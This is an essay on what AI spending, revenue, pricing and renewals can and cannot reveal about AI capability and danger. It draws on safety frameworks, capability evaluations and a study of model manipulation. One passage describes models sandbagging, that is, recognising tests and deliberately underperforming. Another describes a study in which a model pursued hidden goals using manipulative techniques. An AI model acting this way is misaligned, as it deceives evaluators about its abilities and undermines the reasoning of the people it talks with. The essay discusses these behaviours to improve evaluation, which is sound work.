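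Suppose a firm can spend $100 billion on a technology that would bring in $3 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores delay and risk. The bet is worth making if

chance of success > cost / gain from success

which here is 100/3,000, or 3.3%. If the directors think the chance is 5%, the bet is worth $150 billion on average and costs $100 billion, so they should make it. They should also expect to lose the money 19 times out of 20.

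An outsider who trusts the directors' judgement can infer from the spending only that they put the chance of success above 3.3%, and even that depends on knowing the size of the prize. If success would bring in $300 billion, the same spending would imply a chance of at least 33%. People who expect AI to transform the economy should therefore infer less from a given investment about how likely that is, because a larger prize justifies investing at lower odds.

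Several things can reduce the necessary chance further:

| Situation | Minimum chance of success |
|---|---|
| The original bet | 3.3% |
| A rival would otherwise take $2 trillion of the firm's existing business if the technology arrived | 2.0% |
| The firm could sell the data centres for $60 billion if the technology failed | 1.4% |
| The firm has already spent $80 billion and needs another $20 billion to finish | 0.7% |

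A customer who renews a subscription pays the full price again, after another year's experience with the product. A firm that finishes a half-built project pays only the remaining cost, so its decision to continue can be weaker evidence that the technology works than its decision to start.

Larger budgets would reveal more if the potential payoff stayed the same. Spending $740 billion in pursuit of the same $3 trillion would make sense only if the chance of success were about 25% or more. But firms may have raised their budgets because they now expect a larger payoff, and an outsider can't easily tell whether that is the reason.

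Investors also disagree, and the money comes from the most hopeful ones. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, point to models in which optimists set the price of a share because pessimists can't easily bet against it. The problem is worse for private companies, since outsiders have almost no way to profit from a fall in their value. A start-up can raise a billion dollars from a few enthusiasts even if most investors it approached thought the idea would fail.

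### Whether revenue is better evidence

Revenue should reveal more about current tools than investment does, because it comes from people who have had a chance to use them. The AI developer Anthropic published its figures when it applied to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. If its customers were well informed, Anthropic's tools were worth at least $17 billion to them over those three months. The gains researchers have measured among programmers make this believable for some customers.

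Revenue can still overstate or understate how well a technology works. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to 47%, partly because new, lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off the third-quarter figure. Without them, growth would have been about five percentage points higher. Slower growth may therefore not mean that customers are losing interest, since in a price war a developer could sell a better tool to more people and earn less.

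Revenue can also include money that investors are betting on the future. Wang and Chen warn of circular demand within the AI industry. Suppose a start-up raises $100 million from investors and spends $40 million of it on Anthropic's models. Anthropic records $40 million of revenue, even if the start-up has no paying customers.

The company's losses are also hard to interpret, and they don't show that its tools worked badly or that customers wanted fewer of them. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than power bought under long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations, and without those it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion,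 but most of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of its convertible notes, a kind of debt that holders can exchange for shares.

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments outside that total. Third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion amounts to $68 billion a year, so the $895 billion alone equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Present sales can't justify commitments of that size unless the payments are spread over a very long time. The company is counting on much higher sales, and its third-quarter revenue is only modest evidence that it will get them.

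### When investors lose money on a technology that works

Share prices and investment plans can be wrong even if the technology is as good as its supporters say. One common definition of a *bubble* is the part of a price that expected future income can't justify. Wang and Chen reviewed the evidence up to May 2026 and concluded that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They found strong support for the leading chipmakers, which already have large sales and high margins. They were more doubtful about some privately owned model developers, speculative data centres and application companies with thin profits. They propose tests for bubbles but base their verdict mainly on other people's research, so their paper doesn't establish how overpriced any part of the industry is.

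They also give a condition that a data centre's owner must meet to get its money back. In words, it is

yearly revenue ≥ (cost of building / useful life) + running costs + yearly cost of capital

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and its investors want a 10% annual return. If the equipment lasts five years, the owner needs $4 billion a year in revenue, made up of $2 billion to recover the building cost, $1 billion for running costs and $1 billion for investors. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, the owner needs about $5.3 billion a year. Faster technical progress could therefore make a profitable data centre lose money.

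In the 1840s, investors in British railways lost money on a technology that worked. They invested heavily in new railway companies, and railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost more than half their value by 1850. But the trains ran, and many of the lines built then are still in use. Wang and Chen list overbuilding, debt and land speculation among the causes of railway booms, and conclude that infrastructure can be valuable to society even when investors pay too much for it.

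An example with invented figures shows how overbuilding does this. A company spends £1 million on a line between two towns and expects to earn £100,000 a year, a return of 10%. A rival then builds a second line beside it. The two companies split the passengers and cut their fares, and each earns £30,000 a year. An investor who still wants 10% will now pay only £300,000 for the first line, so its shareholders have lost 70% of their money. Passengers still travel as fast as before, and they pay less.

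Wang and Chen describe a similar pattern around 2000, when telecommunications companies borrowed heavily and laid fibre-optic cables with more capacity than they could sell. The cables eventually proved useful, but often too late for the people who had paid for them. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence that AI doesn't work, just as the boom is weak evidence that AGI is near.

### Why bigger budgets don't mean more capable AI

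AI developers improve their models both by buying more computing power and by finding better *algorithms*, the methods they use to design and train models. Better algorithms let them get more from the same computing power, so investment may be a poor gauge of capability. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do.

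Outsiders typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used for training. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so such a run would account for less than 2% of that quarter's spending.

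Kaplan has inside knowledge that outsiders can't fully check, but independent work also finds rapid algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined the results of many tests with data on how much computing power developers had used. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. If the price of computing stayed the same, a small developer could spend $60 million to match a leading model that had cost $360 million to train a year earlier, or $10 million if it waited another year.

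How a developer trains a model matters as well as how much it spends. *Pretraining*, the first stage, teaches a model to predict text, and researchers measure the model's prediction errors as *loss*. Many developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's combined index of capability, against 127 for GPT-4o. Pretraining loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

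However, better algorithms aren't free. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. In this model, doubling the computing power for research while labour stays the same makes software progress about 37% faster. Doubling both makes it twice as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but they show how heavy spending could lead to more capable models even if each final training run were cheap.

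A developer's total budget is a poor guide to how much it invests in improving its models, because it can use the same chips for research or for answering customers' questions. If it moved a tenth of its computing power from customers to research, its models might improve faster while its spending stayed the same and its revenue fell.

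## How far adoption can indicate dangerous capability

Buyers care whether a tool is worth its price to them, while its danger depends on what someone could use it to do to other people. A developer's models could therefore become dangerous while its sales and budget stayed the same, and a tool that could do little harm can still sell well.

### Why profit and danger have different thresholds

The break-even effect depends only on what the buyer pays and gains. A rough estimate of the danger needs other quantities:

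expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

Suppose a tool costs $1 per attempt and completes a difficult technical job once in 1,000 attempts. Each success is worth $100 to an ordinary customer, so the tool would have to succeed once in 100 attempts for the customer to break even. At its actual success rate, the customer loses 90 cents of every dollar spent and cancels.

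In a hypothetical example, a tool costs $1 per attempt and succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A criminal gang that can cause $50 million of damage with each success has no reason to stop paying for it. For $10,000, the gang can make 10,000 attempts, of which about ten will succeed, causing $500 million of damage. If 1,000 gangs did the same, they would cause $500 billion of damage and pay the seller only $10 million. A tool could therefore fail commercially and still enable disastrous harm.

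### Mistaking a weak tool for a powerful one

An observer who treats purchases of a weak tool as proof that it is powerful raises a false alarm. The campaign in the earlier example, for instance, had good reason to buy ads that won only one extra vote for every 2,000 viewers.

An effect that small is far below what OpenAI once considered critical. The first version of its safety framework, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, reserved its highest persuasion level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. A government that mistook campaign budgets for evidence of such power might restrict fairly harmless tools, and would give their sellers free publicity.

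### Mistaking low sales for safety

A technology can sell poorly for reasons unrelated to its capability. Observers who treat low sales or poor returns as proof that it is weak make the opposite error and are falsely reassured.

Public sales can understate what a developer's best model can do when the developer withholds the model or some of its abilities. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, without releasing it to the general public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

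Selling a technology for its most harmful uses is often illegal, and a developer may ban other uses itself. OpenAI prohibits customers from using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, so its income from openly declared campaign work should be close to zero, however persuasive its models are.

A capability may be useful to very few people. Suppose 100 million people pay $20 a month for an AI assistant and ten of them want it to help with an attack. Those ten account for $2,400 of the seller's $24 billion in annual revenue. The seller's accounts would look the same whether or not the assistant could help them.

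Even useful abilities may take a long time to spread. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to adopt the machines. Recent progress may have made both dates too late, and the wording of the questions can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. But the 69-year gap suggests many researchers expected adoption to lag far behind capability.

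Sarma and colleagues recommend using different evidence for different decisions. Governments can wait for changes in the labour market before adjusting their workforce policies, but they should base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do.

### A capability that appeared without a market

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography, or mathematical methods, that keeps internet data private and proves who sent it. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models.

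The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer and meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the government what they had found, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods.

Nobody outside the companies could have bought these models, so there were no sales or renewals to reveal the ability. Revenue would have been the same if the models had found nothing, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The investment that paid for these models would also have paid for models that were good at something else.

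Testing had already given a warning of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on a newer signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so customers would have had no reason to notice them.

The companies' response to the discovery is more informative than their sales. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Moving sooner takes money and staff time, and the people who decided to do it know about the weaknesses found using the models. But the companies also want to look responsible, and the government had urged everyone to hurry, so the decision doesn't show exactly how serious the weaknesses are.

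### Questions to ask about a spending figure

Six questions help to show how much can be inferred from a purchase. The table applies them to three invented cases.

| Question | A party renews its AI ads | Five translators renew an AI tool | A software maker pays for flaws that AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and who decides? | Donors pay, a campaign director decides | Each translator does both | The company pays, its engineers decide |
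| What can the buyer observe, and how soon? | Clicks within hours, but only one election result | Pages finished each week | Whether a flaw is real, within days |
| How large is the break-even effect? | One vote per 2,000 viewers | 2% more work | One confirmed flaw per $50,000 |
| Do rivals force the purchase? | Partly | No | No |
| Did buyers choose independently? | No, both parties use the same consultants | Possibly | There is only one buyer |
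| Did the spending survive a fair test? | No | Only informal comparisons | Yes, engineers check every flaw |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | About 5 | 40 |

For the party, the ads work if they win votes at an acceptable price. Suppose the director would renew them 90% of the time if they worked, and 75% of the time even if they didn't, because the clicks look good and the other party uses AI too. Renewal is then 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, times as likely if the ads work. An observer who was 30% confident that they work should be 34% confident after seeing them renewed.

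The translators each pay $100 a month and earn $5,000, and the question is whether the tool saves them enough time to justify its price. Suppose each would keep a useful tool 90% of the time and a useless one 30% of the time, so that a renewal is three times as likely if the tool is useful. If they chose independently, five renewals would be 3⁵, or 243, times as likely.

But they may all have followed the same popular reviewer, in which case the five renewals amount to one decision. If there is a 50% chance of this, the probability that all five renew is

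- 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ = 0.745 if the tool is useful
- 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.151 if it is not.

The ratio is now about 5, down from 243, and it raises the observer's confidence from 30% to 68%. Adding more translators would hardly raise that confidence further while the doubt about the reviewer remained.

In the third case, a supplier says that its AI can find serious flaws that the software maker's own engineers have missed. The software maker pays $50,000 for each flaw its engineers confirm, and pays for several in a year. Suppose this would happen 80% of the time if the AI had the ability and 2% of the time if it didn't, for example because the supplier had secretly hired people to find the flaws. The ratio of these probabilities is 40, which raises confidence that the AI has the ability from 30% to 94%. If secret human help were likely enough to raise the 2% to 20%, the ratio would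 be only 4.

A ratio of 40 is evidence that the AI can find flaws, but breaking into well-protected systems without human guidance is much harder. Suppose the observer's original 30% chance that the AI could find flaws included a 5% chance that it could do both. After the payments, that 5% rises only to 16%, because an AI that could find flaws but not attack anything would have earned the same money.

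### Better evidence than spending

The best evidence of how much a model could help someone cause harm is a controlled test. Researchers give a random half of the volunteers access to the model, set everyone the same harmless task that takes skills similar to those needed to cause the harm, and compare the two groups' results. Safety frameworks describe some dangers in terms of how much a model helps people. One criterion in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, is whether a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

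Such tests are often too small. Suppose 10% of people can do the task without the model and 30% can with it. With 100 people in each group, the expected t-statistic would be 3.7, and researchers would almost always detect the difference. With 20 in each group, it would be 1.6, and they would miss a tripling of the success rate more than half the time. The volunteers may also be less determined than a real attacker, and the harmless task may be easier or harder than the dangerous one.

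Direct capability evaluations, in which the model attempts the task itself, rank second for this purpose and first when the danger is that a model could act without a skilled user. They are also practical to repeat for every new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded from evaluations that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI learned this before the model's broad release, without having to wait for evidence from its use by customers or criminals.

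A low score is less reliable than a high one. OpenAI treats any single evaluation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. Tests can also miss rare successes. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of failing 300 in a row. Models may also have seen the answers to public tests in training, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading public tests often become too easy within two years.

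Models may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Suppose 95% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones score low on a test. A harmless model is then 19 times as likely as a dangerous one to score low. If half of dangerous models recognise the test and fail it on purpose, 52.5% of all dangerous models will score low, and the ratio falls to 1.8. A dangerous model would still be 9.5 times as likely as a harmless one to score high. OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

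Holdout experiments come third. They are the best way to measure ordinary effects on sales or votes, because they include people who can ignore the technology. But researchers can't ethically let a random group suffer severe harm to see whether a model causes it, so they have to study milder effects and judge how far the results apply to severe ones.

Payment by verified result ranks fourth. It shows that something produced the result, as with the software flaws, but not how many attempts failed first or how much people helped. It also covers only results that someone will openly pay for.

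Renewal after an independent test is stronger evidence than ordinary renewal, but most of that evidence comes from the test itself. A renewal adds nothing if the firm would have renewed whatever the test found, and most firms in eBay's position kept buying ads after an unfavourable result. If a good result persuades ten firms to renew, an observer should count the test once and treat the renewals as modest evidence that its result applies to those firms.

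### What prices and switching could reveal

Users' choices between models at different prices reveal something about how much they value extra capability. OpenRouter sells access to a wide range of models from many companies. overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026) lists OpenRouter's prices for OpenAI models on 6 December 2026, per million *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model reads or writes).

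| Model | Price to read | Price to write |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, the cheapest | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol Pro, the newest | $2.00 | $10.00 |

A task that involves reading 100,000 tokens and writing 10,000 would cost 30 cents with the newer model and less than half a cent with the cheaper one. An informed user who chooses the newer model must think its advantage is worth the difference of nearly 30 cents. If, hypothetically, the newer model succeeded 90% of the time and the cheaper one 60%, each extra success would cost about $1, so a success must be worth at least that much to the user.

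List prices don't show how many people choose each model or how much more they would pay. A seller could find out by raising the price of the newer model to 60 cents per task for a random half of its users. If 20% of those users switched to the cheaper model and nobody in the other half did, about 20% value the newer model's advantage at between 30 and 60 cents per task, and the rest value it at more than 60 cents.

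Switching between models is harder to interpret when prices aren't set at random. People may change models for speed, privacy or novelty, and stay with one out of habit. Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b and run it without OpenRouter, so some of its use doesn't appear in sales records.

Switching data would be weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous, because most people use models for ordinary tasks, but it could still help evaluators decide what to test. If security specialists suddenly began paying far more for one model than for others with similar test scores, they might have found an ability that the tests missed.

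### How safety frameworks judge persuasion

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that have published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI and Google now treat persuasion differently.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks in version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April 2025. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five conditions:

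- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Evaluations can measure abilities closely related to that harm.
- The harm would be severe, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The harm was not possible in the same way or on the same scale with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

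OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria and that many needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the change. thezvi agreed that society has to respond too, but argued that OpenAI was still responsible.

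The removal is weak evidence that OpenAI's models can't persuade people. A model that swung a close election by persuading voters might cause no deaths and no damage measurable in money, so it could fall outside the framework. The criteria may still change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

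Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) sets a manipulation threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that they could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security for such models, partly because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and society to have ways of defending itself.

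The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has tested whether its Gemini 3 Pro model can manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It distinguishes manipulation, which bypasses or undermines people's reasoning, from persuasion by facts and sound arguments. Advertisers' spending doesn't show which of the two won their customers, since a customer who was tricked pays the same as one who was convinced by evidence.

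Participants rated their views on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and for another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Everyone then rated their views again and chose whether to act on them, including with money.

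The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries. A test on British voters may therefore be a poor guide to how the model would affect Indian investors. The frequency of manipulative techniques in the model's replies did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so evaluators can't just count them. Akbulut and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report as a sign of growing concern about manipulation. They say that standards for evaluating it are still at an early stage.

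OpenAI relies on evaluations and expert judgement to decide whether a model has become dangerous. Google also considers evidence from use after release, including past incidents and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Neither company's framework lists sales, prices or renewals as evidence of danger.

Google comes closest to a market test in its thresholds for AI that does AI research. One is met if AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. To judge such thresholds, Google may use evidence of how much AI has sped up its own research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. That reasoning doesn't apply to manipulation, since a government or a criminal group might try much harder to manipulate people than Google's testers do.
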